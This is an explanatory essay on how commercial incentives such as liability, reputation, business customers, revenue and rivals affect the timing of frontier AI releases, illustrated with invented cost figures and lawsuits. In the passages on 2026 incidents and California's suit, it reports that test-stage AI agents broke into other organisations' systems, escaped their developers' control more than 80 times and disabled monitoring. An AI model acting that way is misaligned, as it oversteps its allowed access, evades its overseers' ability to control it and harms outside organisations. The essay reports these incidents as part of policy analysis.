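# Do commercial incentives slow or speed the deployment of frontier AI, and what would change under state ownership?

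## How does a company decide whether to release a model now or wait?

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Private companies build most of these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. When a company finishes a model, it has to decide whether to sell it right away or hold it back, which can mean testing it further, offering it to a smaller group of users or setting tighter limits on its use. The company has a financial reason to wait if an accident could lead to a lawsuit, but also a financial reason to release the model now if a rival might launch next week.

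Decisions about when to release AI models could have belonged to a government instead of companies. The United States built its first nuclear weapons in a state program, the Manhattan Project, and Congress did not open the way to private nuclear power plants until a decade later. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) contrast that history with AI, where firms have led from the early stages. They argue that commercial incentives are therefore likely to shape how AI capabilities develop, because companies fund research where they expect a return, and how they spread, because companies choose which customers to serve first.

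Gertz and Kilcrease base their claim on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews with AI companies, investors, safety experts and officials, so it is informed judgment rather than measurement. It also leaves open whether commercial incentives speed or slow releases. They decline to argue that any particular market structure is better or worse for security, and they expect a mix of competing incentives in most scenarios. They complain that security experts, when they have considered commerce at all, have focused on the race to release new models and the temptation to cut corners. That complaint seems fair, because a company in a hurry may also have customers who would punish it for a bad release, and nobody can tell which pressure is stronger without weighing both.

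### Three stages of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, usually in stages. Company staff use the model first, often to write the code for its successor. The company may then give access to selected outside users before releasing the model to the public. Many people use "deployment" to mean only this general release, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could cover more than that, and in some it explicitly included internal use.

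The middle stage matters more than it used to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of zero-days (previously unknown software flaws), and it withheld the model from public release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats that decision as a game between a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both of them the newest model, while a pre-release gives it only to the defender and leaves the attacker one generation behind. For the step up to Mythos Preview, pre-release was the better choice across the whole range of costs the paper examines.

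According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), giving selected defenders early access to a model helps only if they have protections in place, such as installed patches, before the general release and before attackers obtain a comparable model by another route.

### Brakes and pushes

A brake is an incentive that makes a developer release later, to fewer users or with more limits than it otherwise would. There are four candidates:

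- Liability: a court may order the company to pay for damage its model does.
- Reputation: a public failure can cost the company the trust of users, recruits and officials.
- Business customers: firms that build AI into their own operations tend to be wary of unreliable products, and can refuse to buy.
- Investors: shareholders may mark down a company that looks exposed to a scandal or a large claim.

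A push works the other way, toward releasing sooner, to more users or with fewer limits. Here there are three candidates:

- Revenue: a model held off the market earns nothing from customers, and a newer one will usually overtake it within months.
- Spending commitments: the company has promised large sums for chips and data centers and needs income to pay them.
- Rivals: a competitor that launches first may win customers who never come back.

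They are only candidates because a pressure can be perfectly real and still too weak to move a release date.

### The decision rule

Suppose a company has a finished model and is considering one more month of testing before it releases. Waiting pays the company when

q × L > m + s

where q is the fall in the chance of a serious incident that the month of testing buys, L is the loss the company itself would bear from such an incident, m is the profit it forgoes during the month, and s is the value of the customers it loses for good. The left side is what the month is worth to the company and the right side is what it costs. Most of the brakes work through L. Revenue works through m and rivals work through s. Business customers can turn up on both sides, since buyers who would not touch a half-tested model also make m smaller: there was less to earn by rushing.

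In this invented example, a month of testing would reduce the chance of a serious incident by 0.5 percentage points. Waiting would cost the company $600 million, made up of $400 million in forgone profit and $200 million from lost customers. If an incident would cost $50 billion, the testing would save an expected $250 million, so the company releases the model now. Waiting makes financial sense only if an incident would cost more than $120 billion. At $200 billion, for example, the expected saving is $1 billion, so the company waits.

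The stock market valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion shortly after its listing in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A $200 billion loss would be about 15% of that. A smaller developer might not have $200 billion to lose, and in that case L can't exceed what the firm has, however bad the accident. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

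The model, the test and the market are the same in both cases, and both companies face lawsuits and rivals. One company releases despite the threat of a lawsuit because that threat is too small compared with $600 million. The same incentives can therefore delay or speed up a release depending on their sizes, so showing that AI companies fear lawsuits or compete proves very little about whether they will release sooner or later.

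The company can also choose the middle stage and release the model only to selected customers for the month. Suppose it earns $300 million of the $400 million that way and permanently loses only $50 million worth of customers. The restriction then costs $150 million, compared with $600 million for a full delay. If it still secures most of the safety gain, say 0.4 percentage points, it is worth $200 million even to the company with only $50 billion at stake, so that company would limit the release even though it would refuse to delay it for a month.

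Of the four quantities, q is the hardest to know, and it can be zero or negative. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a formal model of labs choosing how fast to develop to show that an extra month helps if researchers learn something about safety in it, but only adds exposure if they learn nothing while a risky model is in use. The value of q also depends on what other companies have already released. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose July 2026 figures Commey cites, found that in its cyber evaluations the leading open-weight models (which anyone can download) performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Holding a model back for a month does less to limit attackers when they can already download a similar one for free.

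When a company delays a release, outsiders can't easily tell whether it gave up a great deal of money or would have been late anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company told prospective shareholders that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. It also points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates of its delayed training run.

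Gan's is the formal model closest to the rule. He uses "hurdle" for the reduction in hazard needed to make a lab accept one more month of delay. In the invented example, the hurdle is (m + s)/L, or 1.2 percentage points for the company with $50 billion at stake and 0.3 for the one with $200 billion. Gan models how fast labs do research, while the rule concerns when a company releases a model, and he describes his numbers as illustrative. But his reason for expecting too much speed also applies to release dates. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and it also counts the better odds of winning the market.

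*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a harsher version of this argument, in which a catastrophe harms every competitor equally, whoever deploys first. Because the loss appears in every company's payoff, it cancels out of the choice of when to deploy, and a bigger catastrophe doesn't slow anyone down. That result depends on the loss being perfectly shared. A lawsuit or a lost contract falls on the company that caused the trouble, and L in the rule consists mostly of such losses. For the very worst outcomes, though, a large L may delay release less than it seems to.

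### Society's sum

External harm is the damage from a release that falls on others and that the developer never pays for. Economists have worried about such harm since Arthur Pigou wrote about it in 1920. If an AI model helps someone shut down a hospital network, for example, patients suffer much of the harm, while the developer loses money only through lawsuits, lost business or a fall in its share price.

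In the same invented example, a serious incident would do $500 billion of damage in total. The month of testing cuts the chance of an incident by 0.5 percentage points, so it is worth $2.5 billion to society. Having the model a month earlier would be worth, say, $1 billion, including the company's own profit. Customers lost to a rival count for little or nothing in this total, because the rival's gain offsets the company's loss. On these figures society should wait. The company still releases, because it has only $50 billion at stake and its calculation, though arithmetically correct, leaves out the $450 billion that others would pay.

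Commey writes a private lab's objective in much the same way, as profit minus the share of the harm that the lab bears. That share is 10% for the company with $50 billion at stake and 40% for the one with $200 billion. Raising it to 40% was enough to make the second company wait for a month. It does not follow that the company waits long enough. Testing usually finds the worst problems early, so suppose each further month buys less safety than the one before, while the costs of waiting stay the same:

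| Invented example | Fall in the chance of an incident | Worth to the company (L = $200 billion), against a cost of $600 million | Worth to society (harm = $500 billion), against a cost of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.5 points | $1 billion: wait | $2.5 billion: wait |
| Second month | 0.25 points | $500 million: release | $1.25 billion: wait |
| Third month | 0.15 points | $300 million: release | $750 million: release |

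This company delays its model by a month, which costs it $600 million, and it can honestly call that caution. But the best delay for society would have been two months. A delay that is careful given the company's own costs and benefits can still be too short given everyone else's, so the fact that a delay was expensive does not show that it was long enough.

A company can also wait too long. If a month's earlier use were worth $3 billion to the public because the model speeds up medical research, with the other figures unchanged, society would prefer immediate release. The company with $200 billion at stake would still wait, because most of those benefits go to patients and none appear in its accounts. Commey describes a related case, in which a lab restricts a model to protect its subscription income, though outside defenders would have put wider access to good use. He also describes the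 reverse, in which a company gives its model away to undercut a competitor and strangers are harmed by its misuse. In his view, a lab's private ranking of the options is a poor guide to the social one, and the invented figures illustrate how it can lead to releasing too early or too late.

### Slowing release, slowing training and limiting internal use

A company can slow down at several points, which news reports tend to treat as one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presented the delay Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 as a pause in release, but the article describes a training run pushed back by at least six weeks. Anthropic had announced three measures. According to Scripps News, it paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next one from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a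 newly trained model in research on future models. Smaller-scale internal research continued, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. OpenAI had also delayed training and release separately. In September it paused the training of its most advanced models, and a week later it held back the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

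A company that delays a release but goes on using the model internally gives up sales and keeps its technical lead. Delaying training puts that lead at risk. Limiting internal use slows work on the next model, and the public may never notice the limits.

Most commercial restraints apply when a company releases a model, because customers can't reject or complain about a product they haven't been offered. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties also apply mainly to external releases, although the versions used internally often have weaker safeguards. These include "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all. Gertz and Kilcrease add that a company may see less need for guardrails on a model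 it never expects to sell, but they grant that keeping a model internal also keeps it from most of the people who would misuse it.

A model can do harm before it is released, however. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model under test had broken into other organizations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents by date. In OpenAI's case the target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey reports that OpenAI investigated and identified the main driver as a research model used only inside OpenAI.

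## Does the risk of being sued slow releases?

The threat of a lawsuit raises L, the company's own loss from an incident, which makes another month of testing more valuable to the company. Injured people can sue a government only where it has consented to be sued, a protection private developers don't have.

In the United States, most of the rules come from tort law, the largely judge-made law that lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls existing regulation of frontier AI "anemic" and expects tort law to govern many of its risks until legislatures pass stronger laws.

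### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence, which means causing injury by failing to take reasonable care, is the one tort that clearly applies to AI developers already. A claimant has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

A duty of care is easy to establish when someone has been physically hurt, because anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury owes others reasonable care. It is harder to establish for financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence rules, the customer could recover nothing from the developer or anyone else, because the duty to protect people from purely financial loss is narrow. He calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes that courts recognize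 a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

Courts consider industry practice when deciding whether a company breached its duty, but common practice is no defense if it was unreasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio, which was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost, even though most tugs had none.

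That is close to the decision rule for releasing a model, except that the court counts everybody's losses. In the invented example, a month of testing cost society $1 billion and saved it an expected $2.5 billion. A court with those figures could find that skipping the test was a breach. If the accident happened, the developer would then owe the full $500 billion, instead of the $50 billion it had counted. If negligence law worked perfectly and companies could always pay, it would push them toward the release date that is best for society.

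A claimant rarely has those figures. Ramakrishnan expects that if a chatbot encouraged a child's suicide, for example, the family would probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But the search costs money, which lowers the settlement they can get and may stop them from suing at all. He would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone if that behavior is bad enough.

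Many legal scholars would go further and impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, with the two fixes just described. Much of the benefit of a general-purpose model goes to people who never pay the developer. A company that has to pay for every harm but collects only some of the benefits may withhold useful functions, as the company in the earlier medical example did. A court applying negligence can take the benefits to other people into account.

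Claimants could also sue under product liability, the law of defective goods, which does not always require proof of negligence. It is unclear whether this law covers AI models, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Product liability also applies only to things that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover damage done by a model that the developer is still using internally. Negligence law does not have this limit, which Ramakrishnan counts among its advantages.

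### When a user or a criminal does the damage

Causation is harder to establish when another person's actions contribute to the injury. Someone else's crime does not automatically excuse the party whose carelessness made it possible, and courts usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A developer can also be negligent in giving a very dangerous model to the wrong customer, even if the model works as designed. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should have the same responsibility as a nuclear power operator with inadequate security, which remains liable for what intruders do.

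OpenAI is asking courts to place much more of the responsibility on users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (News, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed his "improper use" of ChatGPT. Families of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued. *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times) describes one widow's claim that the chatbot failed to recognize the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. OpenAI responded that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026).

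Suits over a school shooting in Canada in February 2026 involve a different duty, the duty to warn. Psychotherapists must alert the authorities to a patient's credible threats of violence. OpenAI told a federal court in California that it should not have to meet that standard, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). The province of British Columbia has also sued, accusing the company of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

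These cases concern chatbots and individual crimes, but the rulings will matter for more powerful models too. Much of the worry about a new frontier model is that someone will use it to attack a network or make a weapon. If courts decide that the criminal alone is responsible, L excludes most of that harm, and the developer has no legal reason to wait for better safeguards against misuse. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 California statute that bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't bar them from blaming a human user.

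### Damage larger than the company

In a 1986 paper, the economist Steven Shavell showed how a firm's incentives change when it is judgment-proof, or unable to pay for all the damage it causes. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. If a court could reach only $150 billion of the developer's assets, the developer's expected liability is $150 million, so its calculation leaves out 85% of the expected harm.

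Shavell also showed that the choice between strict liability and negligence matters more for such a firm. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and halves the chance of a disaster, which saves society an expected $500 million. Under strict liability, the company pays whenever a disaster happens, so the precaution reduces its expected bill from $150 million to $75 million. The company won't spend $100 million to save $75 million. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the same precaution saves it the full $150 million and the company takes it.

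This partly supports Ramakrishnan's position. If the precaution cost $300 million, society would still gain a net $200 million from it, but the company would refuse to take it under either rule. The advantage of a negligence rule also depends on a court being able to tell, after a disaster, which precautions the developer skipped.

The $150 billion figure is close to what Anthropic has on hand. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion in the prospectus the company published in October 2026, along with roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. In a bankruptcy, the computing suppliers could file claims alongside the victims.

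Anthropic's stock market value is a poor guide to how much victims could collect. Most of that value reflects expected future sales, and few customers would stay with a company whose model had just done a trillion dollars of damage. Shareholders would lose that value even if nobody sued. The prospect of that loss may well make them careful, but that caution isn't an effect of tort law.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

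The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a model causes a modest accident that could easily have been a disaster. The extra sum would reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took, and the victim would not have to prove malice.

In the example, the developer would be unable to pay for $850 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the company account for that $850 million, the court would have to award $8.5 billion in punitive damages when the minor accident happens, which the company could pay. If the company expected such an award, it would take roughly the full $1 billion of expected harm into account before releasing the model.

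In this example, the punitive award would be 850 times the damage, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. An award of nine times the damage would be $90 million, which would add only $9 million to the company's expected bill.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and specialists disagree enormously about that chance. The scheme would collect nothing if the catastrophe came without a smaller accident first. Ramakrishnan, who lists Weil among the scholars who would replace negligence with something stricter, worries about suppressing useful functions, and that worry applies more strongly when the damages are larger. Judging by the arithmetic, I think Weil has identified the right gap, but American courts could fill only a small part of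 it under the present limits.

### The missing insurers

Compulsory insurance is a more familiar remedy. Insurers charge careless customers more, so a developer would pay for part of a distant loss through this year's premiums. The United States did something similar for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the act capped the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims would get that much quickly, but the damage could exceed the cap.

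Frontier AI largely lacks this insurance. Anthropic says in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes its warning that it may be unable to get some AI cover, "leaving us exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses." Companies have reason to list every risk in a prospectus, since investors can sue over what they leave out, but these warnings fit what insurers have been doing.

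In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relayed a Financial Times report. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead. A month later the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general business policies across 49 states. Insurers don't necessarily put the exclusions they file in every policy, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far.

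Some specialized AI insurance policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude systems the policyholder can't explain, and hardly anyone can fully explain a frontier model.

A developer without insurance pays moderate claims itself, which ought to make it more careful about them. But it also has no insurer with money at stake in the largest losses and therefore a reason to insist on more testing before release.

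### What the chatbot suits changed

The best test of liability so far comes from lawsuits by families who say that chatbots drove their relatives to harm themselves or others. In the first prominent case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company runs Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases, according to Ramakrishnan. The settlement left the legal questions unresolved.

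The two companies changed their products at very different speeds after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September 2025, about five weeks after the Raines sued. It had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia's suit. These changes can't be credited to lawsuits alone, since both companies also faced regulators and bad publicity, and California had just passed a law letting people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

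Teachers, staff and students who survived the Canadian shooting filed thirty more suits on a single day in September 2026 (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*). In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' accusations echo claims about social media products that Meta settled in August. Private suits filed in October included one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the lawyers in that group of cases pleaded both negligence and product liability, so the negligence claims could still proceed if a judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

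OpenAI has lost some preliminary rulings. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its suit alongside a separate one on behalf of the mother. The ruling addressed whether both cases could run at once, not whether ChatGPT was to blame, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

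No public evidence links any of these suits or settlements to a delay in releasing a frontier model. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT, on October 1, a month after the 30 Canadian suits and two weeks before the eight states sued.

This is partly because, for this kind of harm, changing a feature costs a company much less than delaying a release. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company expects $2 billion in claims over the life of a chatbot. Parental controls and better crisis responses cost $50 million and prevent half of those claims, so the company builds them. A month's delay costs $600 million and might prevent another $100 million of claims, so the company releases on time and adds the safeguards when they are ready.

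Liability could still delay models without leaving a case to find, because a company that fears a lawsuit may wait and so avoid the accident. Ramakrishnan suggests that much of the industry takes some of these risks seriously "perhaps partly because of its exposure to tort liability", and cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as an example of such caution. But he doesn't separate fear of lawsuits from the company's other reasons, and the evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than his "perhaps partly".

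### California's suit over the escaped agents

The 2026 intrusions led to a different kind of case. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August about the attack on Hugging Face (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which under California law means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

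These claims avoid several obstacles in negligence law. The state doesn't have to show that a particular person was hurt, and its claims don't depend on whether OpenAI had put the models on sale. No court has yet ruled on whether the claims are sound.

The fines could be tiny or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, far too little to influence a release. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

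The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. An order could matter more than the money, because a judge who required stronger containment before further testing could delay a model directly, however much the company valued releasing it a month earlier. Of the cases against OpenAI described here, this one has the clearest route to delaying a frontier model.

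It also illustrates the side effect of liability that Ramakrishnan finds most disturbing. Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including the count of 80 incidents and a report that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to investigate less or write less down. Outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover these risks, so Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to check the developers' work before anyone is hurt.

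Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that careful records protect a responsible developer. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation could reduce liability. Both effects seem plausible. A record that a company found a problem and fixed it helps in court, while a record that it found the problem and released anyway is among the most damaging evidence it could face. Liability therefore gives a company a reason to test thoroughly if it is prepared to delay a release, but a reason to test less if it isn't. Testing less thoroughly makes q smaller in the decision rule.

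### Could Washington take the brake away?

Tort law is mostly state law, so Congress could weaken it by passing a federal law that overrides it, which is called pre-emption. In November 2025 some members tried to attach such a provision to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), and the final bill left it out. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't abolish state tort law by itself.

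Pre-emption need not remove every legal duty. Ramakrishnan cites a federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would combine pre-emption with a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty. Another bill, the AI-LEAD Act, would let people sue developers under federal rules modeled on product liability. How the bills would affect release dates depends on their details. A federal agency could act before anyone is injured, but if only the agency could enforce the duty, families like the Raines would lose their own claims.

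In late 2026, the states were still using their own laws against OpenAI. Europe has moved away from a common approach to AI liability. Kierans and colleagues note that the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

### Which harms a developer has to count

Liability puts the most pressure on a company when an identifiable person has already been seriously injured, the chat logs show how the model contributed, and the company can afford the damages. The lawsuits over teenagers' use of chatbots fit this description, and the companies changed those products. Claims of this size mostly give a developer reason to add safeguards to its next model rather than delay its release.

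Harm spread across many people is harder to bring to court. If a model's bad advice costs a million people $50 each, the total is $50 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $50. Class actions and state attorneys general can collect some of it if someone can trace the losses to the model. After a catastrophe, the victims would have every reason to sue, but the company could not pay them, and courts can't yet make it pay in advance.

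Liability law only partly covers harm from a developer's internal use of its own model. Victims can in principle sue for negligence, especially if someone is physically injured, but probably can't use product liability. If a runaway agent causes a company only financial loss, a court may find that nobody owed the company a duty of care. California is trying to use public nuisance law to fill that gap. Until a court accepts that argument, developers have weaker legal reasons to be careful with a model they use internally than with the same model when customers use it.

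## Do reputation and business customers slow releases?

A company can lose business over a bad release even if nobody sues. When a chatbot makes the news for giving dangerous advice, people who have never used it may trust its maker less, and some users may cancel.

Business customers have more formal ways to put pressure on a supplier. Before a bank builds a model into its systems, its staff carry out a security review of how the supplier protects data and controls access. The bank then negotiates how much of the time the service must work and how long the supplier may keep the bank's data. It can also threaten to switch suppliers. A buyer like this may not mind bad headlines about the supplier as long as the model works well.

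Bad publicity can still affect sales and contract terms. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### How long Google waited

Google is the best-known case of a company holding back a chatbot to protect its reputation. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, Google already had a similar system called LaMDA. Employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer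 If It Moves Too Fast*, which excerpts a CNBC report, quotes Dean as saying that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". His comparison makes sense because people relied on Google for correct answers, and a startup had much less trust to lose.

On February 6, 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google unveiled its own chatbot, Bard. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, when a European telescope had taken them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value on February 8. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) attributes the loss to the mistake.

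A Reuters report in The EastAfrican, *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), attributed the fall partly to the mistake and partly to a disappointing company event and investors' worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose 3% when it announced that it would put ChatGPT into its products, according to The Conversation. Investors may have been punishing Google for carelessness, for being late, or for both, and nobody can tell how much of the $100 billion loss was due to each. Any part that was due to lateness gave Google a reason to hurry.

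Google had more to lose by waiting as those ten weeks passed, because people who wanted a chatbot could now get one elsewhere, while the reputational risk that Pichai and Dean described did not shrink. Engineering may have taken up some of the ten weeks, so caution may have stopped delaying the release even sooner. On the invented figures used earlier, a month of testing would be worth $500 million to a company with $100 billion at stake, so even the risk of a loss as large as Alphabet's would not quite justify the $600 million cost of waiting.

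Embarrassment still affected Google's products afterwards. In 2024 the company paused the wider launch of its Gemini image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and Pichai admitted, "We got it wrong." But that May he also said that "on the balance, yes, we are moving boldly", according to Business Insider (2024). Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, told staff that the company would not hold back AI search features over "occasional problems", as Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reported. Google, which had once kept a whole chatbot off the market to avoid mistakes, was now releasing products and fixing them when they failed.

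Consumers can also object to a company's conduct rather than its products. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT claimed that 2.5 million people had pledged to drop ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart, according to Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. The campaign counted the pledges itself, and people who pledged may not have cancelled. Even if all of them left, they would be about 0.25% of the billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in August.

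### What business buyers ask for

Managers can say in a survey that safety comes first and then buy the cheapest model, so records of what firms pay for are better evidence than what they say. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of the main sources. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people who answered a McKinsey survey said their organizations regularly used AI. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. The two figures cover different groups and measure different things, so the gap does not mean that McKinsey's respondents lied.

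Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but it overrepresents venture-backed technology firms, as Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) points out. It also leaves out large corporations that manage their expenses through other companies. Ramp also sells a tool for managing AI spending, so it benefits when customers worry about AI costs.

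With those cautions, cost looks like the main complaint. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Tech Times. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model ever released, but the model cost roughly twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and accounted for only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in its first month. Some firms made cheaper models the default for all their staff, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

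Buyers also want reliable service. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was so strong in spring 2026 that Anthropic ran short of computing power and had frequent outages. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reports that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, listed complaints about outages and declining quality among the threats to Anthropic's lead. A company short of computing power therefore has a commercial reason to limit how many people can use a new model.

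Data terms can also put buyers off. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Anthropic drew criticism for telling Fable users it would keep their data for 30 days, and that Kharazian suggested the model struggled partly because of its strict data storage requirements. Some Claude users also objected to Fable 5's guardrails, Mint reported.

Only some of these demands make a developer more careful. A buyer who can't tolerate outages or wrong answers gives it a reason to test for longer, but one who dislikes guardrails gives it a reason to loosen them. Short data retention protects the customer's secrets, but a developer that deletes conversations quickly can't check them later for misuse.

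Business customers are well placed to make demands of AI developers. Ramp (2026) reports that 52% of the firms on Ramp that used OpenAI or Anthropic used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian writes that firms that had signed or seen contracts with the two companies told him the customer usually had more bargaining power and the terms were not very restrictive. The largest buyers have even more power. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of what firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), and two customers account for roughly a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic (2026). A developer would have to take those few buyers seriously if they asked for another month of safety testing.

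But customers who can easily leave after a failure can do the same when a product is late. Kitson reports that companies regularly switch suppliers when a new model comes out. The threat of switching therefore raises both s, the value of customers lost by waiting, and L, the loss from an incident, in the decision rule. The large movements in Ramp's records seem to follow products and prices. In April 2026, for example, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points and the share paying OpenAI fell by 2.9. Tech Times credited these changes mainly to Claude Code.

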